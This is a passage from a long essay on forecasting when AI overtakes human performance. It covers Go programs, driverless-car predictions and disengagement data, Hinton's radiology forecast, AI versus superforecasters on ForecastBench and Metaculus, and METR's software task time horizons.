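Neural networks thus broke the trend of 2012 to 2015, but the timing was much less surprising compared with the long-run average of one stone a year. At that rate, a projection from Zen's win in March 2012 reaches 9 dan in September 2015, and one from Crazy Stone's win in March 2014 reaches it in September 2017. AlphaGo and Zen both reached 9 dan between those dates. The average worked because a three-year stall and a sudden gain roughly cancelled out, which a forecaster in 2015 could not have known would happen.

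### What it meant to overtake a human player

In both games, it was unusually easy to define when machines overtook people, because players agreed on what counted as winning and ratings or handicaps put every player on one scale. Human ability was also nearly fixed. Coles estimated that the best chess players gained about 2 points a year. He noted in 1994 that speech, robotics and common-sense reasoning had no comparable scale, and that defining one would be part of the problem. The same limit applies to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, which Littman (2016) called "a relatively narrow achievement" in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*.

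A Go program's rating reflects results against opponents who play normally, and someone who studies the program's weaknesses can do far better than the rating predicts. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave HandTalk a 20-stone handicap and won, although the program had recently held its own against 6-dans with an 11-stone handicap. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human in ordinary play, using a trick that researchers had found by training another program to attack KataGo.

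Programs have overtaken the champions at chess and Go, but professionals still make a living from tournaments and teaching because spectators and sponsors pay to see people play each other. The professionals use the programs to prepare.

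## Driverless cars and radiology: early forecasts that human work would be overtaken

In the mid-2010s, executives and scientists predicted that AI would soon take over driving and reading medical scans. These tasks are parts of people's jobs, whereas a chess or Go program only has to win games. Most of the forecasts failed to distinguish three events that can happen many years apart. First, AI may match people on a test, such as a supervised drive or a set of scans with known diagnoses. Second, it may do the whole job reliably without anyone standing by to correct it. Third, it may reduce the number of people who do the work for a living.

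### Forecasts from the car industry

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Teslas still needed a supervising driver in 2018 |
| August 2016 | Ford | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Ford had no such service in 2021 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | People drove nearly all Lyft rides in 2021 |
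| November 2017 | Dan Ammann, General Motors (GM) | A large-scale launch of driverless taxis in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch |

In *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, Durbin (2016) reported that Ford's chief executive called the plan a transformational moment for the industry. Zimmer, in *Lyft Co-Founder*, expected the change to reach the whole country. Such views were common at the time. The roboticist Brooks recalls that for several years most car companies promised fully driverless software in consumer cars well before 2020.

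GM relied most openly on the slope. Ammann told investors that "if we continue on our current rate of change", GM would be ready for "the most complex environments" in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). SupplyChainBrain reports that GM's confidence came from "exponential levels of improvement" over the previous 18 months. In the same week, GM showed reporters its test cars, which had trouble with double-parked vehicles and traffic cones. (Six years later, activists in San Francisco were still stopping driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.)

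Musk gave his two-year estimate to Fortune (2015). Two months earlier he had said three years, and had suggested that such revisions could measure AI's acceleration, since no quantitative measure existed (Electrek 2015). But a forecaster's revisions are opinions, influenced by enthusiasm as well as evidence. In January 2016 Musk said that within two years a Tesla would be able to cross the country to collect its owner, charging itself on the way. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) notes that a coast-to-coast trip seems to have taken place nine years after Musk promised one, though people had to charge the car.

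### Miles between interventions

The best public evidence of improvement came from California, which required companies testing autonomous cars on its roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often the safety driver took over because of a fault or a danger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls such a takeover a disengagement. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, did by far the most testing.

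| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 1,250 | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | × 4.1 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | × 1.1 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | × 2.0 |
| 2019 | About 13,200 | × 1.2 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | × 2.3 |

The 2015 figure comes from Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, the 2016 and 2017 figures from The Robot Report, and the 2018 figure from Waymo (2019). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the 2019 figure, and Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, gives the 2020 figure. The distance doubled about every 13 months over the five years.

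Forecasts based on this series depended heavily on which year's gain was extended. *Safety Case Templates* puts the American crash rate in 2018 at 4.7 per million miles, or one crash every 213,000 miles. Early in 2017, someone who assumed that the latest fourfold annual gain would continue would have expected Waymo to go that far between disengagements by about 2019, the year GM had in mind. A year later, the latest gain was only 9%, and the same method would have given a date around 2059.

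Cruise's early figures were even more misleading. Harris reports that its rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. Had the rate kept falling at that pace, Cruise's cars would have gone more than 100 million miles between disengagements before the end of 2019. In 2020 they averaged 28,520 miles. Cruise had driven less than five miles in June 2015, so the starting rate was based on only a handful of disengagements.

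The companies also counted differently. Waymo's test drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but Waymo reported only the cases in which its engineers' simulations showed that the car would otherwise have done something unsafe. Bosch reported 1,467 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2016, about 8,000 times Waymo's rate, but Harris warns that this does not make Waymo's cars 8,000 times safer. Tesla reported no disengagements in 2015 and 182 in 2016, nearly all of them in four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.

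Companies could also improve their figures by choosing easier roads. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, complaining that companies "carefully curate demo routes" and avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians. Conversely, a company that moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre may report worse figures even as its cars improve.

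In February 2019 Waymo said its lower disengagement rate showed that its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later it said the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into what the cars could do, according to Claims Journal (2020). Vogt called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. He had no obvious reason to criticize the measure, since Cruise's own figure had just improved by 134%.

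Even consistent counts of disengagements would not have shown when driverless cars would overtake human drivers, because human drivers have no disengagement rate. The extrapolations above compared disengagements with human crashes, which amounts to comparing cars' near misses with people's accidents. By 2020 Cruise's disengagement rate was almost as low as Waymo's, yet Waymo went on to run a large taxi service and Cruise left the business.

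California stopped requiring the reports in April 2026. Companies must now report hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a car has one serious failure every 10,000 miles. A passenger who rides ten miles a day would wait nearly three years, on average, to experience one, and almost every demonstration would go perfectly. But people are very reliable drivers by this standard. American roads see a little more than one death per 100 million miles. If the car has to go 100 million miles between serious failures, it needs to become 10,000 times as reliable:

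doublings needed = log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 13.3

| Miles per serious failure | Ten-mile trips without one | Years to 100 million miles, doubling yearly | Years to 100 million miles, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 99.999% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 million | 99.9999% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 million | 99.99999% | 0 | 0 |

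The car in the first row completes 99.9% of its trips without a serious failure, but it is still 13 years from the target if its reliability doubles every year. Over those 13 years, its success rate will rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone judging the car by riding in it will see no difference between the first row and the last.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a failure and what standard the car has to meet. Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 2016 and calculated that nine of them would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. That is one collision every 71,000 miles, about one and a half doublings short of the average American crash rate. Counting all 124 disengagements, the gap was more than five doublings, and comparing disengagements with road deaths makes it 14 doublings. At one doubling a year, Waymo in 2016 was between two and 14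 years from human reliability, and none of these comparisons is obviously the right one. The most lenient comparison overstates the cars' reliability, because Waymo chose the roads they drove on.

Each doubling is also likely to be harder than the last, because faults become rarer as the car improves. A million miles of testing exposes about 100 faults in a car that fails every 10,000 miles, but only one in a car that fails every million. Engineers therefore have to drive twice as far after each doubling to find the same number of faults. Simulation helps, and Waymo had simulated more than seven billion miles by early 2019, but engineers cannot simulate a situation that they have neither recorded nor imagined. METR, a research organisation that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, also estimates that this length grows much more slowly in self-driving than in software work.

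Proving that a car is safe takes even more driving. If failures occur at random, a car has to go about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one per 100 million miles. Companies with California test permits drove a combined total of just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The state now requires 50,000 miles at each phase of testing a car, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That distance is enough to expose common faults but provides almost no evidence about rare ones, so manufacturers must also submit a structured argument that the car is safe.

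### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars. In September 2026 it opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counts 13 metropolitan areas. The fleet has about 4,000 cars, and Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

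In California alone, Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, points out that weekly rides were only about 8% above their April level. Growth had stalled over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, 48% of them without a passenger.

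The cars still depend on people. Waymo's remote staff helped them 161,824 times in those three months, or about once every 200 miles. Unusual events can also stop many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights had gone out. Cars running identical software may all fail together, unlike human drivers, who make mistakes separately.

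Driverless cars compare well with human drivers on safety. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities, and estimated that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. That estimate is based on a handful of such crashes, and comparing deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles. Since 2021, federal regulators have received reports, across all companies, of two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, seven of which caused serious injuries.

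Comparing raw crash rates would be misleading, because California counts any contact by a Waymo car, however slight, while human drivers often don't report scrapes. Hubbard gives Waymo's rate in California as 6.0 collisions per million miles, compared with an American average of 4.7.

GM's Cruise eventually ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and claimed along the way to have improved its cars' performance by a factor of well over 1,000 in four years (VentureBeat). In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business. GM said Cruise had driven more than 5 million driverless miles (S&P Global). Even a perfect record over that distance would have been weak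 evidence of how often its cars would seriously injure someone.

### A bet settled after sixteen years

In November 2010 the writer Ryan Avent predicted that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee bet him $500 that she would. Under the terms set out in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent would win if, on his daughter's sixteenth birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, fall asleep and wake up at an address in Philadelphia. The car had to be commercially available, and nobody could help guide it, on board or remotely.

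Lee listed what separates a prototype from a product instead of extrapolating a trend. The car would have to cope with bad weather, careless owners and its own broken parts, and its maker would have to survive lawsuits and satisfy regulators. He thought 16 years might be enough to solve either the technical problems or the legal ones, but he expected the legal ones to be solved second, because politicians would not take them up until prototypes had safety records comparable to human drivers'. He thought that was at least a decade away.

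Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, as he reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In *AI Summer*, Lee and Ball say he was right for the wrong reasons, because logistics and many rare situations had held Waymo back more than regulation had. He was pessimistic enough about the whole process to win, even though he misjudged which part would be slowest.

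Avent was closer to being right than the result suggests. By the time he lost, people without licences could already ride alone in driverless taxis in several American cities. The bet required a car to travel between cities without remote help, which is much harder. At Waymo's recent rate in California, a car would need help about 0.7 times on average over the roughly 140 miles from Washington to Philadelphia, though it may need less help on motorways than on city streets.

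### Hinton's forecast for radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He reasoned that a deep learning system could get far more experience than a doctor. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* worked out that the ten years would end in November 2026.

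Few people in the field seem to have thought this was outlandish. Gans, an economist who was in the room, remembers no objection from the other AI researchers on stage. Image recognition was improving very fast. In its best-known annual contest, the winning program's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015, mostly because of deep learning. Scans are images, and hospitals had millions of them with diagnoses attached.

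Hinton's forecast was reasonably good on tests of image reading. In a 2020 study in *Nature*, a Google system scored higher than all six radiologists who read the same mammograms. In a later Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44% fewer readings, though a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Both studies covered only one kind of image and one disease, whereas a radiologist has to notice any abnormality on a scan.

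Demand for radiologists kept rising. The Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists at its Rochester site in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the number of American radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and radiologist vacancies were also at a record high.

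These hospitals were using AI as a tool for radiologists. A Mayo radiologist told the New York Times that software she had helped develop saved her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examined a kidney image (The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). Unlike a program that reads images, radiologists also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures such as blocking a blood vessel while watching the patient's scan.

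Saving time does not necessarily reduce employment either. Suppose reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves that time. The radiologist then needs 20% less time per patient, so the same staff can see 25% more patients (1 ÷ 0.8). Employment falls only if the number of patients grows by less than 25%. Ageing populations need more scans, and faster readings may lead doctors to order more. Hinton's forecast left out demand, which accuracy tests cannot measure.

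AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it does not support his advice to stop training radiologists, because better image analysis alone does not show that hospitals will need fewer of them.

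Gans rightly separates the prediction from the advice, because they carry different risks. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have finished in the early 2020s, when hospitals were short of radiologists. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would have been much worse, and training replacements would have taken years. A radiology resident who was in college when Hinton made his forecast later wrote an essay for The New Republic. If the forecast's shorter date had been right, the resident would have had no profession to join.

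### Test, job and employment

| Event | Driving | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Matching people on a test | Seemed close in demonstrations by 2015, though nobody had agreed on a test | Yes, for some kinds of scan, by about 2020 |
| Doing the whole job reliably | Yes for taxi rides in parts of 14 cities, with remote help | No |
| Reducing employment | No visible effect nationally | No, employment and pay have risen |

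Driverless cars have come closer to replacing people than radiology software has, although the software has gone further on tests. One reason is that a taxi company can choose where and when its cars work. Waymo could start in a few sunny suburbs and add streets as the cars improved, selling each ride as a complete service. A hospital can also hand over one kind of scan to software, and since 2022 European rules have allowed one program to report on normal chest X-rays by itself. But the hospital still needs a radiologist for everything else, so it pays for only a little less work.

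The effect of driverless cars on employment is so far too small to see. In the mid-2010s, the Center for Global Policy Solutions estimated that 2.86% of American workers, or roughly four million people, drove for a living. It tried to work out how many would lose their jobs if fully autonomous vehicles arrived quickly, but they have arrived slowly. Even if each of Waymo's 4,000 cars did the work of three drivers, they would replace 12,000 people, or 0.3% of those who drove for a living. At the same rate, 20,000 cars would replace 60,000 people, or 1.5%, mostly ride-hailing drivers in a few large cities.

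## AI and expert human forecasters: a predicted crossing date that can be scored

Forecasting allows a fairer comparison of people and AI models than counting disengagements does, because both can put probabilities on future events and researchers can score them by the same rule. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the scores of large language models and estimated that the models would match the best human forecasters in November 2026. In July 2026 it announced that several AI systems had probably done so.

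### The Brier score

The institute measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and perfect foresight gives 0. No real forecaster can reach 0, because some events are partly random. If an event truly has a 70% chance, the best possible answer is 70%, which scores 0.21 on average.

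These comparisons use superforecasters as the human standard. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme of the 2010s that ran forecasting tournaments and identified the most accurate participants. A company called Good Judgment now sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses.

### How ForecastBench compares people and models

The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from public data (for example, will a measure of expected inflation be higher in a year?). The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites (for example, will a person set foot on Mars by 2030?). For these questions, participants on the main leaderboard also see the probability that the source website showed ten days before forecasts were due.

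The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model in October 2025, answered none of those questions. The raw scores can't be compared directly because one set of questions may have been easier.

The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price, so forecasters get credit only for doing better than the market. On data questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered. If model A scores 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on questions they share, and model B later scores 0.01 better than A on other questions, the method puts B 0.02 behind the superforecasters, even though they have no questions in common. Any error in either comparison carries over into the result. The final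 score gives equal weight to the two kinds of question.

### The extrapolation and its revisions

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. They estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The crossing formula then gives

0.020 ÷ 0.016 = 1.25 years

The models reach parity in January 2027 if we count from October 2025, or in May 2026 if we count from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. The published date of November 2026 falls between the two, presumably because it comes from a line fitted to a series of models rather than from GPT-4.5's score alone. The 95% interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that parity would take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two, so the extrapolation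 was closer to Cowen's prediction.

In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the gap at 0.017 and the past year's improvement at 0.015 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They kept the predicted crossing date of November 2026 and narrowed the interval slightly. The best model now scored 0.102, which implies a score of about 0.085 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but published scores shift as more questions resolve and the institute updates its difficulty estimates.

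People who relied on judgement instead of extrapolating a trend line expected parity later. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* on 16 July 2026. Cassi AI had the leading system, followed closely by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI had matched the superforecasters on data questions in May. On market questions, Cassi's system first moved ahead of them on 29 June, according to *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the benchmark's data (Dominus, 2026).

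| Forecast made | Questions | Predicted parity | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | Statistical tie by July 2026 |
| October 2025 | Data | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | May 2026 |
| October 2025 | Market | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | Late June 2026 |
| January 2026 | All | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 | Statistical tie by July 2026 |
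| January 2026 | Data | June 2026 | – | May 2026 |
| January 2026 | Market | August 2026 | – | Late June 2026 |

In both sets of forecasts, the date for all questions is later than the dates for the two halves. This is possible because a different model can lead on each half. In October, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on data questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions.

The July announcement also used a looser standard than the forecast. The forecast gave the date when the trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, while in July the institute tested whether the data could rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The other systems had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. A noisy comparison is less likely than a precise one to rule out equal accuracy,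 so a slightly worse system can count as level. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes the overall table that the institute posted that day, which still had the superforecasters in the top row. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, that they might change as more questions resolved, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

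### Objections to the human benchmark

Within weeks, Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving machines with human forecasts from two years earlier. The people who made those forecasts also worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in, and the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials found that teams consistently beat individuals.

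The age of the human score matters less for scoring the October forecast than for describing the present. The forecast was about when AI would reach the 2024 human score, and such a forecast needs a fixed target. But the result cannot show that AI matches superforecasters working in teams today, who can use AI themselves. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that round to update the human score but leave the design flaw in place if participants again work alone.

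Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Data questions suit a machine that can look up long series and calculate how often something has happened before. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events, but its own examples included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that climate records can settle this, which makes it effectively a data question. The company's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection is easy to check against the examples and seems right. Many of the superforecasters in the February survey had said much the same, and expected an early AI win that would not mean much.

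The company's other evidence comes from a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, they held the probability of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The test covers only one kind of question, and the sample is small because the Fed makes only about eight scheduled rate decisions a year.

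### Copied market prices

Bastani and colleagues had themselves reported in October 2025 that several models were copying the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Half of its overall score therefore reflected other forecasters' accuracy more than its own. *Not So Fast* notes that the July announcement did not mention the problem.

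Dominus calculated the effect of copying on ForecastBench scores. The website now converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better. Always answering 50% earns a score of 50, and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
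| Copying the older price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The institute's own model runs, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The institute's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |

The institute's standard runs scored barely better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given the price. Giving them the price improved their scores a lot, but they would have done better by copying it unchanged. Cassi's system scored above both copying baselines, so copying cannot explain its result, even if it looked up the latest price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

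The difference between Cassi and the superforecasters is much less certain. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, yet these count as much toward their overall score as 521 data questions. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None, including Cassi and the superforecasters, did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because others had singled them out before the analysis. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so its score may still be partly due to luck.

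The index also moves when nobody's accuracy has changed. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their margin over the market stayed the same. It fell because the scale depends on the average difficulty of all market questions, and newer questions were harder. A trend line through the published index would have wrongly shown the superforecasters getting worse.

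### Specialised systems and plain models

The October trend line came from the institute's own runs of general-purpose models, with simple prompts and no access to news. That month, the institute opened the benchmark to outside teams, who could use any tools they liked. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. On market questions, it then compares its answer with the market price and reconsiders if they differ a lot. Bastani and colleagues reported in January that this last step alone improved its score by nearly 0.01, or about seven months of progress at the October rate.

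The line and the system that crossed it thus belong to different series, but the difference is not extreme. xAI's entry, which tied with Cassi's in January, was a new model with web search and a few standard tools, averaged over eight attempts. Bastani and colleagues had warned in October that models with news access would probably do better than their figures.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November 2026 that general-purpose models were about six months behind specialised ones, and expected the general-purpose models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. If that is correct, the original forecast was nearly right for general-purpose models and a few months too late for specialised systems.

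### Metaculus as a second measurement

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids several of these problems. In each tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answers about a hundred questions that AI programs, or bots, also answer. The professionals make new forecasts for each tournament, and they have three days to discuss and answer each question. Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. It forms a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so a bot cannot join the team through luck on the shared questions.

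Metaculus compares the teams with a different score. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, it is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the bots gave about 18% less probability than the professionals did to what happened, for example 66% instead of 80%.

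| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes 0 |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports that the professionals' lead was far too small to distinguish from chance. In July, when Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, the latest published comparison was a year old. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September.

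A near-zero average can hide differences between questions and between forecasters. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the rest, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

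Extrapolation would have failed badly on this series. A straight line through the first four results falls by 3.5 points per tournament, so a forecaster extrapolating in mid-2025 would have concluded that the bots were falling further behind and would never catch up. Metaculus later pointed out that the intervals were so wide that the bots' true standing might not have changed over that year. During the same period, the institute could see steady improvement on ForecastBench, where each model answered hundreds of questions and the record went back to GPT-4 in 2023.

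Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. When it ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen but still describes such contests as "more like exhibition results" than strict tests. With so few questions and hundreds of entrants, winning always takes some luck.

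### How well the slope forecast did

The institute's extrapolation did well. Its central date was about four months after a statistical tie was announced, and its dates for the two kinds of question were off by at most three months. It also came closer than the median forecasts of superforecasters, experts and the public. But it was a single forecast, with an interval more than two years wide. Settling the strict version, in which an AI system's overall score passes that of current superforecasters, still requires a new round of human forecasts.

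The forecast was also an easy one to get right, because the gap was so small. Models had improved by 0.030 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, in just under two years, and had only 0.020 left to go. With so short a distance, the choice of curve hardly matters:

| Assumption about future gains | Years to close a gap of 0.020 |
|---|---|
| 0.016 every year | 1.25 |
| Each year's gain 20% smaller than the last | 1.3 |
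| Each year's gain half the last | 1.5 |
| 0.008 every year | 2.5 |

A 20% yearly shrinkage can put a distant target permanently out of reach, but here it delays the predicted crossing by less than a month. Forecast errors generally grow the further ahead a forecast looks, and this one looked only 13 months ahead. The target was also nearly fixed, as in chess, because the superforecasters had given their answers in 2024 and only the difficulty adjustments could change their score.

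The same line would be useless for a longer forecast. If the best models kept improving by 0.016 a year after matching the superforecasters, they would reach a Brier score of 0 around the end of 2031, which would mean predicting every outcome correctly and with certainty. The improvement has to slow before then, but nobody knows at what score. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. A tie in 2026 would be consistent with their prediction, but equally consistent with AI being about to pull ahead.

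## The length of software tasks AI can complete: one trend, several fitted curves

A Brier score cannot fall below 0 and most test scores stop at 100%, so any improvement in them must eventually level off. The research organisation METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which has no such limit. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI fails half the time. It was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and about a working week for the best models of late 2026. METR describes the growth as exponential, but its estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months, and other researchers have fitted flattening curves to the same data.

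### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one that takes eight hours is to write code that makes a trading simulation run 30 times faster. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human time.

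Each AI then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With β at 1, an AI with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The formula has the same form as the one for chess ratings, with the AI as one player and the task as the other. The researchers then plot the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

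A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour sums do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

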